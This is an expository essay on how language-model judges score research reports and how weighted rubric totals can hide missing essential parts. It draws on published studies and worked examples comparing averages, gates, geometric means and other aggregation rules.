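A judge's comments can be more critical than its marks. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of research articles. In several cases where the human score was low and the AI score wasn't, both reviews pointed to limited significance and weak methods, but the AI review was more positive in tone. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash called the analysis methods appropriate and said the sample's limitations should be acknowledged.

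The study suggests that the models adopt authors' positive framing of their own work. A bus report that confidently presents a thin cost estimate might get a high mark for the same reason, although the study didn't include AI-written reports.

*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 60 papers. The experimenters changed five numbers in the text of a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it, then had several language models review the result. For every model, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

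In another version, the experimenters deleted the numbers. No reviewer's score fell by more than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper, so an evaluator who saw only the score could not have told that the numbers were missing.

*PaperAnchor* counts an error as found if the review quotes the wrong value. That is too generous, because a reviewer can repeat a wrong value in a summary without noticing the error. Some of the missing penalty may come from errors that the reviewers overlooked.

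It is easier to examine how faults affect marks when the judge must label each fault's severity. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) built such a judge in *The Last Human-Written Paper* for research artifacts, packages of claims, code, evidence and records of failed attempts that other AI systems can use. The judge scores six dimensions from 1 to 5 against written descriptions and labels each finding as critical, major, minor or a suggestion. The final grade depends on the average score and on minimum scores for the dimensions.

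In the audit, critical findings did not lower the scores as the instructions required, and rounding up then moved 17 of the 23 overall averages past the acceptance threshold. Using software to calculate the grade from the unrounded average would fix the rounding problem. To make critical findings lower the scores as required, the evaluator would also have to stop relying on the judge to make the deduction.

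### A preference for middle marks

People who rate things on a scale often avoid its ends, and some judges do too. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied this pattern with clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing a given time, and a trained person scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognizable) to 5 (accurate). The main test used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score, so a judge couldn't do well just by giving most drawings middle scores.

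GPT-5 came within one mark of the human score on 92% of the drawings. Its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Only 22 of those 100 got a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

At the ends of a scale, errors can only go inward, so any imperfect judge would make some errors toward the middle. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. Its scores erred toward the middle 25.6% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slope of GPT-5's scores on the human scores was 0.049 lower than the image model's, a small but statistically significant difference.

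Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can recognize extreme cases but avoids extreme marks. Their results support this at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2 of those that deserved a 1, so it could partly distinguish the two groups. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 of those that deserved a 5, which looks more like a failure to tell good drawings from excellent ones than avoidance of the top mark.

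Zhang and colleagues removed medical language from the instructions to see whether it was making the models cautious. GPT-5 did worse without it, scoring 5% of top drawings correctly, down from 22%. They suggest that models may instead learn to avoid extreme marks from training on human preferences, but they didn't test this.

If judges preferred middle marks, they would mark the best reports too low and the worst too high. In K-Bench, all three judges instead gave 8s and 9s most often, or nearly so, and also gave many low marks. The result from the clock drawings therefore shouldn't be applied to research reports without checking where their marks fall.

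### Showing the judge several reports at once

The most direct remedy for grading reports in isolation is to let the judge compare them. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in choosing language models for a team. An interviewer, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, questioned each candidate over four turns and scored it from 1 to 10. All ten candidates in one pool got 9 or 9.5, although their answers visibly differed in quality.

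Cao and colleagues then showed the interviewer up to ten anonymous transcripts side by side. The new instructions told it to look for concrete differences, such as a missed edge case, and to give equal scores only to answers of indistinguishable quality. If candidates were still tied, the interviewer finally had to rank them, and Cao and colleagues turned the ranks into small score differences.

This procedure always spreads the scores out, even if the candidates are equally good, so the wider spread is not evidence of accuracy. Cao and colleagues recommend the interview method for keeping deliberately misaligned models out of a team, which suggests that its scores reflect some large differences. But they recommend the method as a whole, which doesn't show that the second round of scoring was more accurate than the first.

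Comparison also makes a score depend on the other items in the batch. To reduce this effect in a larger pool of 32 candidates, Cao and colleagues averaged scores over three rounds with different batches. Batches of long reports would also require a lot of reading, since ten reports of 7,500 words each would give the judge 75,000 words in one pass. DeepResearch Bench reduces the reading by comparing each report with a single fixed reference.

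A judge comparing reports can notice that one is missing a subtask if another report in the batch includes it. For example, a judge that reads a bus report with an assessment of winter range next to one without it has a good chance of noticing the gap. If every report omits the subtask, comparing them won't help. Comparison also doesn't prevent the halo effect. The judges in Arena-Hard Auto always saw two answers together and still gave nearly interchangeable marks on different criteria.

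### Describing the levels and warning against clusters

Another remedy is to define what each mark means, but this alone did little for Cao and colleagues. Their first-round instructions reserved 9 and 10 for technically flawless answers that address subtleties and assigned 7 and 8 to correct but generic ones, but the interviewer still gave every candidate at least a 9.

K-Bench describes what scores of 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10 mean for each dimension. An 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits, and the instructions reserve 9 and 10 for work of publishable, expert quality. They also warn "Do not cluster scores in the 6–7 comfort zone" and tell the judge to give work with real gaps a score between 3 and 5.

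All three judges in K-Bench gave more 8s and 9s than 6s and 7s. Across the eight dimensions and the overall mark, gpt-5.6-sol gave an 8 or 9 in 37% of cases and a 6 or 7 in 26%. The corresponding shares were 55% and 18% for grok-4.5, and 59% and 16% for qwen3.8-max. In about a third of all cases, qwen3.8-max gave a 9, although the instructions reserved that mark for expert work. All three judges received the same warning, so the results can't show what it changed.

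The written levels didn't give the judges a common standard either. Two judges gave two models averages above 8, while gpt-5.6-sol gave no model an average that high. The judges' average overall marks were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. But they ranked the nine models almost identically, with an agreement of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. Without human scores, K-Bench can't show which judge applied the standard correctly, or whether the instructions made any of them more accurate.

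Small changes in how the levels are written can also move the marks, even when the meaning of the levels stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges grade the same answers under slightly different instructions. When the five levels were listed from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest, GPT-4o's mark changed on 23.6% of 2,780 answers. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed its marks on 18.2%. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the figures were 46.2% and 30.5%.

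Li and colleagues also added a reference answer with a score of 5, which changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's marks. The reference gives the judge new information, so these changes aren't necessarily errors. But an evaluator who adds a reference partway through a study can't compare the scores from before and after.

The evidence for scored examples is better. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 30 scored clock drawings, five for each level, its average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 marks. It scored 52% of the top drawings correctly, up from 22%, and 41% of the bottom ones, up from 35%. The examples therefore reduced the compression but didn't remove it. The method is harder to use with long reports, because 30 examples of 7,500 words each would add 225,000 words to the instructions.

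Written descriptions of score levels can help judges account for missing components if the descriptions mention them. For example, K-Bench's description of a 5 for fulfilling the task includes a missing requested item, such as a figure or table. But the overall mark is holistic, and judges are told that it isn't an average of the dimensions. A run can also lose points for many other reasons. The 767 runs without any output file averaged 5.26, compared with 6.68 for the rest, but a majority of the judges called 37.5% of them fully successful. Some requests only needed a written answer.

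K-Bench's judges could also choose from 16 kinds of failure, and they chose "missing artifacts" in 22.6% of their assessments. An evaluator can learn more about a missing file from this label than from the overall mark.

### Using the judge's token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a number or a piece of a word. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next one. A judge that prints an 8 may have been almost certain of the 8 or close to printing a 9. The evaluator can recover this information by weighting each mark by its probability. On a ten-point scale, with $p_k$ for the probability of mark $k$, the score is

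$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a mark of 8 for each of two bus reports. For the first report, it assigns 0.1 to a 7 and 0.3 to a 9, and for the second, 0.3 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 9. The most likely mark is an 8 for both, but weighting each mark by its probability gives scores of 8.2 and 7.8. This method breaks the tie using a difference already present in the judge's probabilities, and it gives the same result every time for the same input.

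Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with printed marks on ten collections of answer pairs and seven collections of rated answers. For the pairs, they broke ties between printed marks at random. In a third test, they used the method to rank answers from 22 models and compared the results with rankings by GPT-5-Mini. Each cell below gives the result for printed marks first, then for weighted scores.

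| Judge | Pairs in the correct order | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

For three of the four judges, weighted scores better predicted which of two answers was preferred. They hardly changed the correlation with the ratings, so they mainly helped with close comparisons. For the fourth, Qwen3 14B, they made all three results worse.

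The accuracy gains didn't depend on a wider spread. The weighted scores of Llama and Selene-1 varied little but ordered more pairs correctly than their printed marks did. The weighted scores of the Qwen models and Phi-4 varied much more, and these judges include both one that improved and the only one that got worse.

Girrbach and colleagues got somewhat better rankings from Qwen3 14B with a probe, a small classifier they trained to predict answer quality from the judge's internal activations. The probe put 78% of the pairs in the correct order, compared with 74% for the judge's printed marks. A probe needs its own training examples, and these results on short answers don't show how well it would work on reports of several thousand words.

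A weighted score can change even when the printed mark stays the same. If a bus report leaves out the winter range assessment, the probability of a 9 may fall slightly and lower the weighted score by a few tenths. But the evaluator still gets one number for the whole report, and a clumsier introduction could lower it by the same amount, so the evaluator can't tell from the score which subtask is missing.

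## How strong parts hide missing parts in a total

Even if a judge had none of these habits and scored every part of every report correctly, the total could still mislead, because the usual formula for combining the parts lets strong ones make up for weak or missing ones. Averaging also pulls totals closer together, so some of the narrow band may come from arithmetic rather than from the judge.

### A missing part costs at most its weight

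Most rubrics combine the scores of the parts with a weighted average. If part $k$ has a score $x_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$, the total for a report with $K$ parts is

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

A report that leaves out part $k$ gets $x_k = 0$, so it loses at most $w_k$, even if the reader can't do without that part. Each subtask in the bus rubric has a weight of one twelfth, so a report can still score 0.92 if it never compares electric buses with the cost of keeping diesel, a comparison the city can hardly make its decision without.

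Two bus reports scored by stage show how offsetting works:

| Stage | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cost model | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risks | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Recommendation | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Report A is solid throughout. Report B is faultless except for its cost model, which contains little more than a rough purchase price. B scores 0.6 lower than A on the cost model and 0.2 higher on each of the other three stages, so with equal weights the two reports get the same total.

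The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several measures of a country's performance into one index, points out that the weights in a weighted average express trade-offs, although people usually choose them to express importance. A report that loses one point on part $j$ can make up for it with $w_j/w_k$ points on part $k$, and this rate stays the same however low part $j$ already is. A weight of 0.25 for the cost model therefore determines how many points on another stage make up for a point lost on the cost model, without making the cost model necessary.

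The OECD handbook warns that if every item counts equally, a dimension with more items gets more weight. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 bus items, with ten about evidence, because facts are easy to list, and only two about the cost model. The cost model is then worth 10% of the total. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of rubrics for language models in *Not All Criteria Matter*, where they argue that equal weights treat minor and overlapping criteria like essential ones. They have a model compare the criteria two at a time and derive weights from its answers. This can improve the relative weights, but strong parts can still offset weak ones.

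Labeling a criterion as essential doesn't prevent offsetting either. The "must have" label in *LifeSearch*, like "mandatory" in ResearchRubrics, isn't part of the scoring formula, which uses only a separate numerical weight.

### Gaps in published totals

E2E-Bench-Hard is a benchmark in which AI systems carry out complete research projects. The judge reads each system's report, code and output files and marks every rubric item as met or not met. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that their system met 416 of 507 items (82.1%) across the 40 test tasks, with an average score of 0.816. But it met every item on only four tasks. Human annotators had checked that each item was necessary for a valid study, so by the rubric's standard, the other 36 studies all lacked something necessary.

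Some of the missing parts were central to the task. On a task about answering questions from hybrid evidence, the system never completed the required algorithm for using that evidence and didn't repeat its experiments, but it still met 10 of 12 items and scored 0.833. A study of text classification scored 0.50 with no credit for measuring accuracy, testing statistical significance or replicating the experiment. Li and colleagues also cite a baseline that does no research and only fabricates outputs, yet scores about 25 out of 100.

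Systems with opposite strengths can also get similar totals. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinanceGym, a benchmark of 400 financial research questions, each with a cutoff date. Some rubric items cover facts that a system could find before that date, and others cover later developments that a good analysis should anticipate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.1 out of 100 on the facts and 9.9 on anticipation, for an overall score of 34.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.8 and 12.8, for an overall 33.2. Each system led by about three points on one part, but their overall scores differed by only 0.9, roughly the size of the standard error. Claude's overall score is also far from both of its part scores.

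### Why averaging narrows totals

For a total to be very high or very low, most of its parts have to be high or low together. If they aren't, the differences partly cancel. The effect is easiest to calculate when all $K$ parts have equal weights, the same standard deviation $s$ across reports and an average correlation of $r$ with one another. The variance of the sum of the parts is then the sum of $K$ variances, each equal to $s^2$, and $K(K-1)$ covariances, which average $rs^2$. Dividing by $K^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

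$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{Ks^2 + K(K-1)rs^2}{K^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)r)}{K}$$

With $s = 0.3$, the standard deviation of the totals is:

| Average correlation between parts | 4 parts | 12 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With 12 unrelated parts, the totals are less than a third as spread out as the scores on any single part, even if the judge is perfect.

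The correlation is positive if systems that are good at one part tend to be good at the others, or if a judge's general impression raises or lowers all the marks together (a halo effect). A judge without this effect may therefore produce a narrower spread of totals than a judge with it. The correlation can be negative if the parts compete for space or effort, for example when a long evidence section leaves little room for the cost model. It can't fall below $-1/(K-1)$, and at that value all the totals would be identical.

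Splitting a rubric into more items and averaging them can by itself narrow the band of total scores. This happens when the new items capture separate strengths and each varies as much as the old marks did. For example, going from 4 unrelated parts to 20 cuts the standard deviation of the totals from 0.15 to 0.07. The totals don't change if an evaluator splits one mark into three items whose average always equals the old mark. Pass/fail items also vary more than graded marks, which counteracts the narrowing.

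The results for the Qiushi Engine offer a rough check on the formula. Each task had 12.7 items on average, and the system met about 82% of them. A pass/fail item with that pass rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18}$, or 0.38. If the items were unrelated, the scores would have a standard deviation of $0.38/\sqrt{12.7}$, or about 0.11. The actual figure was 0.12. Unrelated items would also give perfect scores on about 8% of tasks, or three of 40, and the system had four. These scores come from one system on different tasks, so they don't show how far apart several systems would be. The items also weren't completely unrelated. On one task, the system lost six of 13 items because it couldn't access two required models.

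Items that nearly every report passes also narrow the totals. If two reports' average scores over 12 items differ by 0.3, adding 12 items that both pass reduces the difference to 0.15. Xiao and colleagues had two judges rate three models from 1 to 5 on coherence, completeness, faithfulness and grounding in sources, using a separate set of 11 tasks. All three models averaged at least 4.68 for coherence and 4.76 for completeness, while their averages for faithfulness ranged from 3.85 to 4.36. A plain average of the four dimensions would range only from 4.40 to 4.68. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.5 Flash would be within 0.02 points of each other, although Qwen was ahead by 0.17 on faithfulness and 0.23 on grounding.

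Narrower totals don't necessarily discriminate worse, because averaging reduces noise too. If every part score contains independent noise with variance $e^2$, the noise in the total has a variance of $e^2/K$. The ratio of real variance to noise variance is then

$$\frac{s^2\,(1 + (K-1)r)}{e^2}$$

When $r$ is 0, the ratio is the same for the total as for a single part. With 12 parts and $r = 0.3$, the total's ratio is 4.3 times that of a single part, so the total separates reports much better than any one part does. At $r = -0.05$, it is 0.45 times that of a single part. Averaging therefore hides differences between reports most when they have different strengths and weaknesses, as reports A and B do.

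### What a total hid in Korean essays

Park and Han (2026) broke a total score down into its parts in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature graded 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote six each. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in all.

The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. The models scored higher on 12 criteria, by a combined 23.39 points, and the students scored higher on four, by a combined 5.04. Most of the students' advantage on those four came from the creativity of the content, where they averaged 4.44 out of 10 and the models 1.39.

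The criteria for spelling and suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the gap between the models and the students. The models received full marks in all 72 spelling ratings and 70 of the 72 style ratings, so these criteria barely separated them from one another. The four models' average totals ranged from 67.67 to 75.94, but spelling contributed nothing to these differences, and average style marks differed by at most 0.28 points.

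The readers also agreed on the total much more than on some of its parts, so high agreement on a total doesn't show that readers agree on each part. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' average was .821 for the total, .405 for creative content and .231 for natural Korean phrasing. One reader gave every model a higher average for phrasing than the students, and another gave every model a lower one. Disagreements on single criteria can cancel out when 16 criteria are added together, and large, obvious differences in spelling make it easier to agree on the total.

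The students had the lowest average total from all three readers, and their average was still the lowest when all 16 criteria were weighted equally. But the study is small, and the readers weren't impartial. They had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay while grading it, so their views about AI writing may have affected their marks.

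### The argument against totals

The case against using a weighted average to choose between reports can be set out in five steps:

1. Some parts of a report are essential. Without them, the report can't do its job, however good the rest is.
2. In a weighted average, strong parts can make up for a missing one.
3. A report that lacks an essential part can therefore score as high as a complete report, or higher.
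4. People use totals to decide which report or system is better.
5. The total can therefore lead them to choose a report that can't do its job.

In a weighted average, high scores on some parts offset low scores on others, so whether this is a problem depends mainly on whether any parts are essential and what people use the total for. If the city only wants a survey of other cities' experience with electric buses, it may not need a cost model. A developer who wants to know how much of the work a system completed can reasonably use an average. Li and colleagues interpret their score this way, as a measure of how much of the required research the system did and not of its quality.

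An evaluator might try to fix the problem by giving essential parts more weight. Suppose one bus report scores 0.6 on every part, and another is perfect but has no cost model. If the cost model has weight $w$, the incomplete report scores $1 - w$, so $w$ must be above 0.4 for the complete report to score higher. If three parts are essential, each needs a weight above 0.4, which is impossible because the weights must add up to 1.

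A rubric that doesn't fix the weights of its criteria can also leave the winner undecided. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, which meets the first two of four criteria. The other recommends a single way in very few words, which meets the other two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

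The two bus reports also tie because the stages are weighted equally. With a weight of 0.4 for the cost model and 0.2 for each other stage, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.68. With 0.1 for the cost model and 0.3 for each other stage, A still scores 0.80, but B scores 0.92. One report would win under every set of positive weights only if it scored at least as high as the other on every stage and higher on at least one.

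Leaving the decision to a judge doesn't avoid the problem. Pan and colleagues told six language models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models had to withhold a verdict if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions ruled out weights and majority voting. In 1,345 such cases, the models still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Whenever a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won more criteria. A judge that decided this way would prefer report B, which wins three stages out of four. In another test, three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helped them follow a stated rule, but a judge can't work out by reasoning how to trade off criteria if the rubric doesn't specify it.

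### When offsetting is right

The main objection to the argument is that some parts can replace one another. If a report on buses has detailed operating data from Oslo, it may not need equally detailed data from Shenzhen. Refusing credit for the Oslo data because the Shenzhen data are missing would penalize a usable report.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, discuss the same problem for countries. A country that scores 0.5 on two measures has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on the first and 0 on the second. They consider a plain average defensible among measures that are close substitutes. For measures that can't replace one another, such as basic needs and environmental limits, they call for a rule that restricts offsetting or prevents it.

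They distinguish these cases by how much of one part would make up for a loss in another, and an evaluator can ask the same about a report. If a fixed amount would always make up for the loss, an average fits. If the amount grows as the weak part gets worse, the scoring should make offsetting harder. If no amount would be enough, the part is essential. For the bus report, the city might accept a better timetable in place of some detail about delivery delays, but even an excellent timetable wouldn't help it work out whether it can afford the buses.

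Experts can also compare two reports with the same average, one balanced and one lopsided, without seeing the scores. If they find the two about equally useful, they accept that strong parts can offset weak ones. If they consistently prefer the balanced report, the average overrates the lopsided one. The reports should differ only in how quality is spread across their parts, or the experts may prefer one for its style.

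Even where offsetting is wrong in principle, it may not change many rankings. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 17 ways of combining scores to ten invented countries. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to a plain average produced rankings that correlated with the average's ranking at 0.88 or higher. The two countries with the most lopsided scores moved the most. Excluding two methods that derive their weights from the data, one country ranked from sixth to tenth and the other from fifth to tenth. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend the simplest transparent method if defensible methods give nearly the same ranking. If the rankings differ more, the evaluator should publish the range of ranks and keep the separate scores visible.

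Two results for language models also favor simple totals. In *LifeSearch*, people ranked reports from seven systems on 30 tasks, and their ranking of the systems closely matched the ranking by weighted total, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the weights of the rubric items, keeping the items and the judge's verdicts the same. Four weighting schemes identified the better of two answers 72.2% to 73.2% of the time with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

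Neither result shows that offsetting is harmless in a single report. A system may omit the cost model on one task and the risks on another, and its average over many tasks can still rank it correctly. The schemes that Qian and colleagues compared are all weighted averages, so they all allow offsetting. The results suggest that the exact weights matter little, but they don't cover a rule that withholds credit when an essential part is missing.

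Offsetting may matter more once developers train systems to raise the total. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that when a country index becomes a target, countries have an incentive to improve whatever is easiest, even if something essential gets worse. A developer who trains a system on the bus rubric has the same incentive. Raising the evidence score from 0.8 to 1.0 adds as much to the total as raising the cost model score from 0.2 to 0.4, and may be much easier.

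## How grading by stage and subtask works

Grading by stage and subtask gives each required piece of work its own score, so a missing piece stays visible even when the rest of the report is strong. The evaluator lists the required work before seeing any report, writes down what counts as done, and has the judge check each piece separately. A formula then combines the scores. The formula determines how much a missing piece lowers the overall score, and can widen or narrow the gaps between systems.

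### Listing the required work

The list of subtasks can come from the request. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes how to check that a rubric covers a request by listing everything the request calls for and looking for at least one criterion that covers each requirement. In one of its examples, the user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric awards points only for professional tone and correct grammar, so an email without a subject line could get full marks.

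Expert work on similar tasks can supply requirements that the request doesn't mention. A city that asks about electric buses may not think to ask about winter range, but a transport planner would cover it. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws its requirements from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, grouped into 99 types. From the reports on oil and gas producers, for example, language models extracted recurring questions, such as which capabilities give a producer an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage can last. The models then broke each question into results that a good answer must deliver, with yes/no checkpoints for each result.

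Wang and colleagues fixed these requirements before scoring any AI-written report. An evaluator who writes the requirements after reading the reports may leave out those that none of the reports meet.

A single expert report is a weak basis for the list of questions. For a typical type of report, one expert report covered only about 54% of the recurring questions. When Wang and colleagues scored ten AI systems only on the questions covered by the expert report behind each task, the average score rose by 10.5 points, and the new ranking of the systems correlated at only 0.60 with the ranking from the full list. Part of the rise came from the shorter list having a higher share of common questions, on which the systems generally did better.

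### Writing pass conditions

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has four design rules for rubric items. Each item should be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable and not depend on the score of any other item.

For the bus subtask on winter range, the evaluator could write three conditions. The subtask is done if the report estimates the range on a cold day and compares it with the city's longest daily route. It is partly done if the report mentions that cold weather reduces range but gives no estimate or comparison, and missing otherwise. Two graders using these conditions should usually agree. They are less likely to agree if the rubric only asks for a "thorough" discussion of range.

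It also helps to describe work that looks right but doesn't do what the task asked. Wang and colleagues call these descriptions negative criteria. If a report should compare a company with named competitors but compares it with an industry average, it gets 0 for that result, even if it passes some checkpoints. The two judges in the study rarely applied this rule, using it 262 and 151 times in 25,164 opportunities.

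### Finding and judging each piece

The evidence for one subtask may be scattered across a long report. Wang and colleagues' judge first selects the passages relevant to each question, and software retrieves their exact text so that the judge can't add anything to them. The judge then answers the checkpoints from these passages and cites a passage for every yes. If the judge overlooks a passage in the first step, the report can lose credit for work it contains.

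To test the method, Wang and colleagues deleted all the passages that answered one question in a report and graded the whole report again. Across 27 questions, the average score for the affected question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted passages barely changed. But the affected question's score did not fall in seven of the 27 cases with the first judge and five with the second, so the judges sometimes failed to detect the missing passages.

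The judge can check all the subtasks in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls should limit the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch chose separate calls for this reason, but reached the same main conclusions when their judges read the whole rubric at once.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judging all criteria in one call with judging them in separate calls, using answers to medical and scientific questions. The single call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. The study measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not against human verdicts. Both judges are small by current standards, so separate calls may help less with the judges that evaluators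 now use.

A drawback of separate calls is that a judge checking only the cost model can't detect that the recommendation quotes a different cost. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge grade each subtask when the AI system submits it, then grade the final set of files, including whether they are consistent with one another. The benchmark contains 11 professional projects with 150 subtasks, and later subtasks build on files that the system produced earlier.

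All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final set than on the subtasks. In one financial project, a system recorded a corrected payment in a note but left the old amount in the table that fed its calculations. Contradictions like this one between files don't account for the whole difference, because the two scores use partly different criteria. Experts agreed with the judge on 93% of 478 decisions about one system's final files.

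### Counting missing work as zero

A judge that finds nothing about winter range might mark the subtask "not applicable" instead of failed. If the scoring software drops that subtask from the average, a report that completes the other eleven gets 1.00 instead of 0.92. DEER (Han et al.) leaves items with that label out of every average, so its scores depend on the judge using the label only when an item really doesn't apply.

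*ResearchFlow-Eval*, the benchmark of complete research projects, has a stricter rule: every item stays in the average, and nobody can declare an item inapplicable after seeing the system's work. Missing work usually gets a 0 or 1 out of 4, depending on the item's written conditions. If the judge's reply is unreadable, the grading software resends the same request instead of recording a zero.

### Combining the scores

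The last section compared two bus reports with the same average. Report A scores 0.8 on every stage. Report B scores 0.2 on the cost model and 1.0 on the other three stages. Other aggregation rules separate them:

| Aggregation rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lowest stage score | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| All-or-nothing, with at least 0.7 on every stage | Pass | Fail |
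| Cascade, with no credit for a recommendation if the cost model fails | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Taking the lowest stage score completely prevents high scores from offsetting low ones, but it ignores how the report did on the other stages. A report with 0.2 on every stage would get the same score as B.

The geometric mean multiplies the stage scores and takes the root. For $K$ stages with equal weights,

$$G = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_K)^{1/K}$$

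For report B, this is $(1 \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 1)^{1/4}$, or about 0.67. Strong stages can still make up for a weak one, but this becomes harder as the weak score approaches zero. If any stage scores 0, the whole report scores 0.

The all-or-nothing rule depends heavily on its threshold. At 0.7, A passes and B fails, but at 0.85 both fail, so the rule no longer separates them.

The cascade rule requires the evaluator to decide in advance which parts depend on which, and what counts as failure. If any score below 0.5 is a failure, B's cost model fails with 0.2, and its recommendation gets 0 instead of 1.0. The total is then (1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 0) / 4, or 0.55. The zero makes sense if the recommendation depends on the costs. If it depends mainly on a legal deadline for ending diesel service, the rule penalizes the report twice for one weakness. Because the formula handles the dependency,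 the judge can score the recommendation on its own, as the design rules of *GIM* require.

A gate is a requirement whose failure caps or cancels the total. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses gates in 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. Each task has 15 yes/no criteria, and the judge sees only one at a time. Five are mandatory, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise,

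$$S = 0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of criteria met in two optional groups of five. Maloo argues that partial credit would reward fluent writing in work that does harm. A contract review that misses the liability clause, for example, exposes the client to risk however well it is formatted.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models, passed the gate on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the optional criteria, which would be worth about 0.30 without the gate. The 12 leading models averaged between 72% and 84% on answers that passed, so most of the difference between the models came from how often they passed. Maloo ran each model three times and reported the best run, which slightly inflates the results.

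Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, publishing the stage scores beside the total lets readers see differences that don't show in the total or apply a different rule. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, one judge gave three systems 67.1, 67.3 and 67.4 on questions that most expert reports address, and 54.2, 47.8 and 51.1 on less common questions. A city that reads the bus profiles can see that B mainly needs a new cost model.

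### How an all-or-nothing rule changes the gaps

Suppose a report has $k$ required parts and a system completes each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it completes all of them is $p^k$. With five parts, equal gaps between systems become very unequal:

| Pass rate on each part | Gap | Pass rate on all five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.77 and 0.44 | 0.33 |
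| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.02 |

The rule more than triples the gap between the strong systems and nearly eliminates the gap between the weak ones, which all score near zero. With $k$ parts, it multiplies a small difference in $p$ by about $kp^{k-1}$. With five parts, the difference grows only if $p$ is above about 0.67. With twelve parts, $p$ has to be above about 0.80, so more systems score near zero.

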